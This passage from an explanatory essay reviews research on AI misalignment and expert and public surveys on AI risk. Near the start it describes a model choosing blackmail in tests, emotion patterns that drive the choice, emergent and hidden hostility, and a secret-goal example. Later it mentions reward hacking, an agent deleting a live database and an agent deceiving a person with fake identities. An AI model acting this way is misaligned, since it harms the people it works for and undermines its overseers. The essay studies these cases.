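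The model seems to have been partly pursuing a goal and partly playing a role when it resorted to blackmail. The threat served its goal, but results in the similar sabotage test depended on the AI's name. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines what happened inside one model as it made its decision. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal pattern that went with each one. They then ran an early, unreleased version of the model through the blackmail scenarios, and it used blackmail 22% of the time.

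The pattern for desperation spiked as the model reasoned that it had only minutes left and settled on blackmail. Artificially strengthening that pattern made blackmail more common, while strengthening the pattern for calm made it rarer. Moderately strengthening the pattern for anger also increased blackmail, but when it was strengthened a lot, the model revealed the affair to the entire company and so lost its leverage.

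That last result is the closest to spite in any of these experiments, because the harm no longer served the goal. But the researchers had to amplify the model's anger pattern themselves to get it. The desperation pattern rose without their intervention, and blackmailing someone out of desperation is different from doing it out of cruelty. Anthropic claims only that these patterns affect behaviour roughly as emotions do in people, and says none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

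In emergent misalignment, what the models say comes closer to malice. A model that talks of harming humanity in answer to an idle question is not pursuing an assigned task, and we would worry about the character of a person who kept saying such things. Yet most of the original model's answers were not misaligned, and those that were misaligned were often comic or sarcastic. Further training on 120 pieces of good code almost removed the problem, whereas human hatred is rarely so easy to remove. The hidden cases that Dubiński and colleagues found are more troubling, because hostility that returns whenever the right context appears is in a sense stable, even if it began as a role.

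The persona theory also complicates the usual argument against the film villain idea. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 against imagining a machine with a human character, when he had no reason to expect developers to train machines on human writing. Marks and colleagues think anthropomorphism is now a useful way to predict what the assistant character will do. They expect that, if their theory is right, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They consider it possible that a model would portray its assistant as bitter about mistreatment, and that the assistant would then sabotage its developer in revenge. No experiment described here has produced such revenge, but the fear of it would be hard to call a simple misunderstanding.

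Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has aims beyond those of the character it plays. On one view, the underlying model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character and has no aims of its own. On another, it is an alien intelligence that uses the friendly assistant as a mask for its own purposes. In one example, the researchers started Claude's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Claude most likely supplied the secret that an AI in a takeover story would have, although the example seems to support the second view. Marks and colleagues point out that paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and that nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded making them.

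It makes little difference to the victim whether a model has a real drive to survive or is perfectly imitating one. As The Next Web observes, the executive in the blackmail test would have received the same message either way. Unlike an actor who plays a murderer with a rubber knife, an agent that plays a blackmailer may have the means to do real harm, such as a working email account.

The difference matters for preventing another such message. Better stories and wider safety training can change the role a model plays, but they do much less about a model that misbehaves because training rewarded misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it.

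## Do experts really worry more about alignment than about malicious people?

Most don't, if "experts" includes everyone who researches AI. In the largest surveys, more researchers worry about people misusing AI than about AI systems with the wrong goals, and specialists in AI risk lean the same way. Both groups still take misalignment seriously, and many give it a probability that few industries would accept. AI safety researchers are the main group that puts alignment first, and their reasons depend less on how often each kind of harm will happen than on whether anyone could recover from it.

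### One worry each

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. They invited authors of recent papers on AI and analysed responses from 4,260 people, about three-quarters of whom worked in universities or research organisations. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for a single answer. These are some of the results:

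| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Malicious use was the most common worry, but it made up only about one answer in ten, so no single worry dominates. Still, respondents named it more than twice as often as alignment and control. One person in the malicious use category wrote that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

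The ratio depends partly on how narrow the categories are. A researcher's fear of losing control of a very capable system could have been counted under alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, safety or disempowerment, which together make up at most 12.0% of answers. Broadening malicious use in the same way, by adding misinformation, manipulation and fraud, gives at most 22.2%. That total is still larger, though some misinformation comes from chatbots' mistakes rather than from malicious people.

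"Misuse" is even harder to classify. Karanam, the team's main coder, read thousands of these answers and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. One answer in that category warned of a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds a lot like malice. Karanam also cautions that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

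Researchers' fears also varied with what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5% of them worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest. The rest were more worried about hype, which 10% of them mentioned. All these answers date from 2024, before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests, so worry about control may be more common now.

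Researchers and the British public largely agree about the harms. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, which gave people the same list of possible negative effects. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact.

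The public and the researchers disagree much more about the benefits, as Americans and experts did in Pew's surveys. In the UK, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The comparison is loose, since the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but the UCL team found no substantial differences when it checked the views of UK-based researchers.

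### Why a question about probability gives a different picture

Katja Grace, who doubts that real AI systems will be relentless maximisers, also leads the best-known survey of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In October 2023, each respondent estimated the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in response to one of three questions:

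| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. These figures and a survey in which only 3.4% named existential risk could both describe the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 90% chance of large-scale AI fraud and a 5% chance of extinction. They might all name fraud as their one greatest worry, so none would name existential risk, even though their median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5%.

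An open-ended question about people's top worry leaves out whatever they rank second, even if everyone ranks it second. It's also unclear whether they should name the most likely harm or the worst one. A question about the probability of a specific harm has the opposite problem, because people have to give a number for something they might never have raised themselves.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the second approach treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism who had also supported campaigns on existential risk from AI, and that some researchers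 suspect the funding influenced the survey's questions.

Grace's results show that wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among people asked about loss of control as among those asked about AI advances in general. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

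*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports a far larger effect from another study. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, but the median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues discuss a similar result from the same research and say that the participants were college graduates. They think AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from such extreme swings, but they have not shown that it does. The researchers' 5% is best read as a sign that many of them do not dismiss the possibility.

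However, the survey's median of 5% probably isn't due to worried people being more likely to respond. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The *FAQ* contrasts the survey's 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey, although O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both UCL figures can be right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people on the mailing list started the survey and 4.3% were included in the final analysis. The great majority of researchers answered neither survey.

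In Grace's survey, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. These answers are better evidence of priorities than the extinction estimates, because the same people rated misuse and misalignment on the same scale.

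They did not dismiss misalignment either. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of these, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but in general they did not think it more valuable to work on now. Many respondents also accepted only the first part of the usual argument that AI will seek power. 82% thought it likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, but respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of 11 traits.

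### What risk specialists put first

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society which AI risks to prioritize. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025.

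Each expert could choose three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for the next five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. Misalignment was not among the top five.

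The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual, then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it:

| Risk | As usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
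| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

A 9% chance of catastrophe within five years, after reasonable precautions, is very high. Saeri and colleagues observe that a 10% chance over that period would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. But the study's definition of catastrophe covers much more than extinction. It includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. An expert who expected a costly stock market crash could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a massacre.

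The estimates for each risk also came only from people who claimed expertise in it. Of the 272, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to study a danger may well rate it higher than others do, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The list of top concerns is less affected by this problem because everyone could choose from all 24 risks.

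The "dangerous capabilities" category covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could do harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. For example, the ability to find weaknesses in computer networks would help both a criminal and a misaligned agent. The category therefore isn't evidence that experts worry more about either alignment or malice.

The experts' written comments show why they disagreed about misalignment. One expected that by 2030 leading models would reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, so a misaligned model could sustain a sophisticated attack on infrastructure. Another thought a single rogue superintelligence was unlikely by then, and expected many narrow agents to do smaller amounts of damage while maximising profit or user engagement. Some objected that AI has no goals of its own. Another expert replied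 by citing a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database. This expert thought the agent had pursued a goal that conflicted with a human one, even if it hadn't formed the goal as a person would.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Some safety researchers suspect that their colleagues rank misalignment lower because they haven't encountered the case for worrying about it. Severin Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with a survey of 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. Field asked how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety.

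Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and 63% for instrumental convergence. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

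Those who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and on its own would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

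Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. That is possible, but worry could also lead people to read about safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who reject the concern may not bother to. Field's survey included a small test of his explanation. Participants read one of four short texts, including an extract in which Russell explains the alignment problem, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is no substitute for knowing a subject, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument.

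Safety researchers in the survey disagreed more strongly than other respondents with the statement about turning AI off. They averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), while academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and most had taken part in the fellowship that funded it. Field also did not ask anyone to rank misalignment against malicious use.

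He asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and their replies contradicted each other. One named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the films. Another named the belief that we can turn off AIs that misbehave, and a third said the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### The case for putting alignment first

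The basic argument is that a system nobody can direct is dangerous in anyone's hands. It is easiest to see if we consider the user's intentions and the system's behaviour separately:

| | Well-meaning user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| The system does what the user intends | The user gets the benefit they wanted | The user can do the harm they wanted |
| The system pursues something else | It may do harm that nobody wanted | It may do harm that even this user did not want |

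Police can arrest a malicious user and a board can replace a reckless chief executive, but neither would help much if the system didn't follow the instructions of whoever was in charge. Good intentions at one company also don't protect people from another company's system. A participant in the Delphi study pointed out that AI developers keep the profits from powerful systems while everyone, including employees of rival developers, shares the danger.

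Alignment can also help against malicious people. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is keeping to a limit its designers intended, against its user's wishes. If developers can't make such limits hold, they can't rely on the model to refuse criminals' requests. But the example also shows that "aligned" is an incomplete description unless it's clear whose intentions take priority.

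The second reason is that an alignment failure may be irreversible. After a wave of fraud, banks can change their procedures and victims can sometimes recover their money. LeCun's remedy for bad objectives also relies on learning from mistakes, which a powerful enough system could prevent. Safety researchers therefore want to solve the problem before such a system exists, even if they think such a failure is less likely than other dangers.

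This is a good reason to give extreme outcomes special attention, but it applies to malicious use as well as to misalignment. An engineered pandemic could kill so many people that civilisation might not recover, and a dictator with obedient machines might never lose power. Most of the misalignment people have observed so far, such as a model cheating on a programming task, is easy to reverse, so the argument for focusing on misalignment depends on how capable the systems become.

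The third reason is neglect, because an extra person can do the most good where few others are working. Banks, police forces and security companies have worked on fraud and hacking for decades, while few people work on keeping very capable AI under control. AI Impacts describes academic AI safety as a small community. Only about 10% of respondents to Grace's survey said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the *FAQ* treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to that community.

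The jobs people choose aren't a reliable guide to what they fear most. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people work on preventing online crime and 1,000 work on alignment. A hundred recruits would increase the first group by 0.1% and the second by 10%. If the two problems were equally serious and equally responsive to effort, the recruits would probably achieve more in alignment. A researcher could therefore choose alignment while believing that criminals will do more damage with AI than misaligned systems will.

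How neglected a problem is can also change. Companies lose customers when their agents cheat or delete files, so they have commercial reasons to work on everyday misalignment. The argument from neglect is now stronger for problems that today's products don't yet have, such as supervising a system that has much more expertise in its work than its supervisors do.

### The case for putting malicious people first

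The argument for worrying about malicious people has fewer steps than the argument for worrying about misalignment. To expect a catastrophe from misalignment, one has to believe that training will produce harmful goals, that a system will pursue them against resistance, and that it will succeed. With malicious use, the harmful goals already exist, since some people want to kill large numbers of others and many more want to steal. They need only a system that has the right abilities and whose safeguards they can get around.

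People already use AI to kill on purpose in war, though the scale is uncertain. One Delphi participant estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, a range so wide that it is little more than a guess. Another participant singled out specialised AI models for biology, because advances in them could make it easier to create weapons.

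Better alignment may reduce this danger only if "alignment" includes respect for the interests of people other than the user. As another Delphi participant put it, "a model may be aligned to its user but not to society". Anyone who can copy and retrain a model may also be able to remove the limits its designers gave it. People who prioritize malicious use therefore tend to look at factors outside the model, such as who can get the materials for a weapon and how quickly hospitals can detect an outbreak.

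The Delphi experts ranked concentrated power second among their concerns. It is related to malicious use, because the people misusing AI may be the ones in charge. Some experts argued that companies developing AI are well placed to capture its benefits and use them to gain more power. Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that the present distribution of power depends on human labour and consent. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with enough capable machines would need fewer of these people, and machines that followed his orders more faithfully would be more useful to him.

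So aligning a system, in the narrow sense of getting it to obey its owner, could make this risk worse. Forecasters also take the political danger seriously. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Not all of that 25% is due to AI, since democracies can fail for many reasons.

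A third group gives priority to harm that is already happening. In Scientific American's article, the researcher van Erven calls talk of extinction "a smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replies that different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi mostly support her view, though only for individuals' worries.

The better argument for this group is that researchers can observe present harms instead of forecasting them. They can test whether a biased hiring system rejects qualified people, measure the damage, and tell whether a remedy has worked. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers and researchers should work together on risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones. But this approach can respond to a new kind of harm only after somebody has suffered it,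 and safety researchers fear that would be too late.

Present harm and malicious use also overlap. One Delphi participant noted that some governments already choose to use AI to discriminate against minorities.

### AI as a normal technology

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to earlier inventions such as electricity, which transformed society over decades as people reorganised factories, laws and habits around it. On this view, people and institutions decide how AI is used and can remain in control of it, so the most useful safeguards are often in the places where people use it.

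Those safeguards include resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to predict who will attack. A hospital with good backups can recover its records whether a criminal, a misaligned agent or a clumsy employee deleted them. Resilience helps less against a system that can keep finding new weaknesses faster than people can repair them. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether such a system is likely.

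The break-ins of 2026 partly support each side. Better security at the targets might have stopped several of them, as supporters of resilience would expect. But the agents reached organisations that had never decided to use them, so slow adoption by society did not protect those organisations.

The UCL survey is weak evidence that researchers as a group hold the "normal technology" view. A researcher can worry most about fraud or misinformation and still expect superintelligence, and 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Two-thirds also thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world, so they were not blaming only users.

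### How official assessments treat both dangers

The main international assessment does not choose between these lists of priorities, and governments do not have to either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. Saeri and colleagues describe the dangers in the 2025 and 2026 reports as ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

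The Delphi study's classification, an updated version of the MIT list that Allaham and colleagues applied to the news, also lists the two dangers separately. Such lists help people avoid overlooking a danger, but they don't show how a government should divide its budget.

Some precautions protect against both malicious people and misaligned models. Saeri and colleagues mention securing a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. This makes it harder for criminals to steal the model and remove its safeguards, and harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to a computer that its developer doesn't control.

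## Why does the gap between popular image and expert concern persist?

Safety researchers have been explaining for about two decades that a dangerous AI doesn't have to hate anyone, yet the armed robot remains the best-known picture of the danger. The gap is narrower than their complaints suggest, since the public, like many AI researchers, worries more about people misusing AI than about machines acting alone. But safety researchers, unlike most other people, put misalignment first. Several common explanations account for different parts of the gap.

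### Reading intention into harm

People often treat a harmful result as intended even when whoever caused it was merely indifferent. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and he approves the programme. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) reports that 82% of the people who read this said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed only "harm" to "help", 77% said the chairman had not helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

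Other researchers have found the same asymmetry across age groups and cultures, and with different stories. Díaz and colleagues found it too, then tested whether anger at the chairman caused it. People who were quick to anger were, if anything, slightly less inclined to call the harm intentional, so the researchers suspect the cause is a less emotional wish to blame someone. Others argue that the judgement is sensible, because breaking a rule reveals more about a person than keeping one.

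The chairman closely resembles two figures in safety researchers' analogies, the indifferent machine and the engineers who flood the anthill. Someone who hears about an AI that destroys a town on the way to its goal may therefore remember the AI as having meant to destroy it. But calling a harm intentional is not the same as calling it malicious, since people can say the chairman harmed trees on purpose without believing that he hates them.

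Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put an AI into a story of this kind. A user asks an AI system to generate money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much each deserved blame on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. Further experiments, with about 320 people, changed who decided what:

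| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks for money and the AI decides to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The human tells the AI to hack banks | 47 | 87 |
| The AI decides to seek power and hacks banks to pay for it | 73 | 49 |
| The AI asks for money and the human decides to hack banks | 26 | 94 |

Participants easily distinguished the first story, a small case of misalignment, from the second, a case of malicious use. In the third story, the AI wants power, like a film villain. Participants blamed it no more than the AI that had simply chosen a bad method, so they evidently didn't need an AI to seek power before holding it responsible.

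The last row is evidence against the view that people are especially ready to see evil in computers. Participants blamed a human who decided to hack banks considerably more than an AI that made the same decision. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants thought the developer had caused the loss about as much as the AI had, so they also considered the role of the AI's makers. An earlier study, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), found that people generally blamed artificial agents about as much as humans or corporations. The exception also went against the stereotype, because people blamed an artificial agent that caused harm less than one that took the same risk but caused no harm.

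People also see minds in machines, though not especially spiteful ones. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 how conscious ChatGPT was. Most (57%) allowed at least some possibility that it was conscious, but half of all ratings were 6 or lower on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants then rated its capacity for 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while the ten related to feeling, including resentment, averaged 12. Participants in another experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, with an average rating of 2.28 on a five-point scale.

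These studies provide good evidence that people see a harmful AI as an agent that made a bad choice, but much weaker evidence that people imagine it bears a grudge. All of them concern existing chatbots or short invented stories, not a future superintelligence.

### Stories need an opponent

A thriller works best with an opponent the audience can see and the hero might beat. A system that lets people die because they don't figure in its calculations is hard to put in a scene with them, and it is likely to win. The blog post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) observes that there would be no film if the humans stood no chance. The *Terminator* films therefore show a roughly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything particularly clever.

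Yglesias (2022) points out in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article for his newsletter Slow Boring, that Skynet's decision to exterminate humanity happens off screen and a character explains it in a few lines. Most of the rest of the film is Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights, so someone who saw it once, twenty years ago, will remember the fights.

That may be why people remember a computer that hates them after watching a film in which the computer acts to protect itself. Even people who write about the subject get the plot wrong. According to skluug, Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article arguing that AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*, but described Skynet in it as a machine that humans had deliberately built to slaughter people.

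Films can succeed without a villain, however. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both hits from 1998, are about objects from space on course to collide with the earth. Audiences apparently accept a threat that has no motives, provided it is easy to see. A comet meets that condition, but an AI system's wrong goal is invisible until the system acts on it. A film can convey even that, as Kubrick's did with HAL's conflicting orders, though he left the explanation to the novel and the sequel.

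The need for drama also doesn't explain why some writers go further and make their machines hateful. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, loathes the last humans and keeps them alive to torture them. A machine without hatred could have been just as dangerous, so Ellison chose the hatred for its own sake.

### Conflict, pictures and famous names in the news

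Journalists have their own reasons to present AI risk as a fight. Conflict attracts readers, and readers recognize a picture of the Terminator without explanation. A warning from Stephen Hawking was news because he was famous, though he did not work on AI. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, the director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls the "AI panic". She describes journalism that stresses possible extinction and so draws attention away from discrimination and environmental damage. The "breakout" headlines about the incidents of 2026 suggest that news coverage still favors drama.

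Yet most coverage is nothing like this, and Nielsen thinks the larger fault is credulity. A 2018 study of the British press by his institute found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in them came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues also found that coverage was largely positive and concerned with economics.

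Computer scientists and technologists nevertheless complain to Nielsen in private that the coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. Experts may therefore be imagining some of the gap between popular image and expert concern. A researcher who reads one silly article about her own field will probably remember it better than twenty dull ones about product launches.

The positive coverage may still feed the fearful picture of AI. The British study found that articles tended to present AI as a collection of technologies able to solve nearly any problem. A reader who comes to think of AI as one thing that can do everything need only imagine it turning hostile to picture Skynet. This is a guess about readers, since the study examined only the articles.

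### The researchers' own words

Some of the villainous vocabulary comes from researchers themselves. In safety research, "scheming" means secretly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate, and "deception" means causing someone to believe something false because doing so helps with the system's task. Neither definition requires ill will, but both words usually describe people who have it. Omohundro compared his chess robot to a sociopath. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine" in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

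In the clearest documented misunderstanding, a technical word misled a journalist but made the danger sound less like a film. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* described AI systems that seek influence. Matthews took this to mean that they would be good at persuading people, and wrote a creepy scenario in which people keep following machines' advice after society has broken down. Christiano had meant influence over resources in general, and gave control of the military as a central example. When a reader pointed out the mistake, Christiano replied, in a comment quoted by skluug, that his word probably gave people the wrong idea and that he should change it.

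The case against these words is therefore plausible but weakly supported. Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI did but didn't vary the words describing it. A test of the vocabulary would describe the same incident to two groups, using a word such as "scheming" with only one of them, and ask both what the machine wanted.

Plainer words could mislead too. An agent that invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code did deceive him, and "inaccurate output" would describe that poorly. The AI Security Institute kept the ordinary word "cheating" and said that it did not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. That is accurate, but a headline is too short to include the qualification.

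### Different expectations of AI

People's fears about AI depend on how capable they expect it to become. Someone who thinks AI in 2030 will be a better search engine has good reason to worry about how fraudsters will use it, but little reason to fear that it will resist correction. Someone who expects it to outperform the best scientists has to ask what it will be trying to achieve.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, measured the difference for Anthropic. In August 2026 they put mostly the same questions to American adults and to the company's staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but had very different expectations:

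| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own present work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong in both groups. The staff seemed to share the other group's theory of how AI affects jobs but expected AI to be able to do more. The same could be true of safety. Two people might agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be a catastrophe and disagree only about whether anyone will soon build one.

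*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, asking half about 2027 and half about 2030. Between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%, so public expectations may be catching up.

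The staff are also an odd comparison group. They came from every department, so most were probably not safety researchers, and they work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress. Their answers show what people close to the technology expect, but the survey did not measure whether they feared what they expected.

People's expectations about how capable AI will become best explain why one person finds misalignment urgent and another finds it far-fetched, but they do little to explain why people imagine malice. High expectations don't produce fear by themselves, since the experts in Pew's surveys were far more optimistic than the public, a difference that the summary of Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam calls "night and day". Low expectations don't produce the film villain either, because anyone who seriously fears Skynet must think machines will become extremely capable.

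### Is the public simply uninformed?

Scholars of science communication have criticised the "deficit model" for decades. This is the view that disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge. Applied to AI, it implies that the people nearest to the technology see it most clearly, and that telling everyone else what they know would close the gap.

In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most certain of the missiles were those who belonged to the programme and relied on its accuracy figures but had not produced them. The engineers who produced the figures knew how many assumptions lay behind them and had doubts. Doubt was also high among opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons, who were furthest from the work. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty between these two groups the "certainty trough".

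Applied to AI, the trough would hold executives, enthusiastic customers and perhaps AI researchers in other specialities. The researchers who test models for misbehaviour would be on the near side and the public on the far side. This would explain why safety researchers and the public can both be more worried than the average AI expert. The researchers have seen the models' faults, and members of the public distrust the people in charge.

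MacKenzie's account fits the AI debate only roughly. LeCun has spent his career building AI and is among the most confident that good design will keep it safe. MacKenzie was also writing about whether a technology works as well as its supporters say. Safety researchers doubt that developers can control AI, but many of them are alarmed because they expect it to work extremely well.

Other evidence counts against ignorance as the explanation. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which Americans who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. It also describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because of the way it discussed emotions and morality. Google rejected the claim, but he knew more about language models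 than most people. In Severin Field's survey of AI researchers, reading a short explanation of the alignment problem hardly changed anyone's opinion.

Experts also disagree with one another, so the public can't simply be called ignorant of what they think. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and that the media pass all these views on to the public. People who hear leading scientists contradict each other have to choose whom to trust.

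### How AI safety became a community

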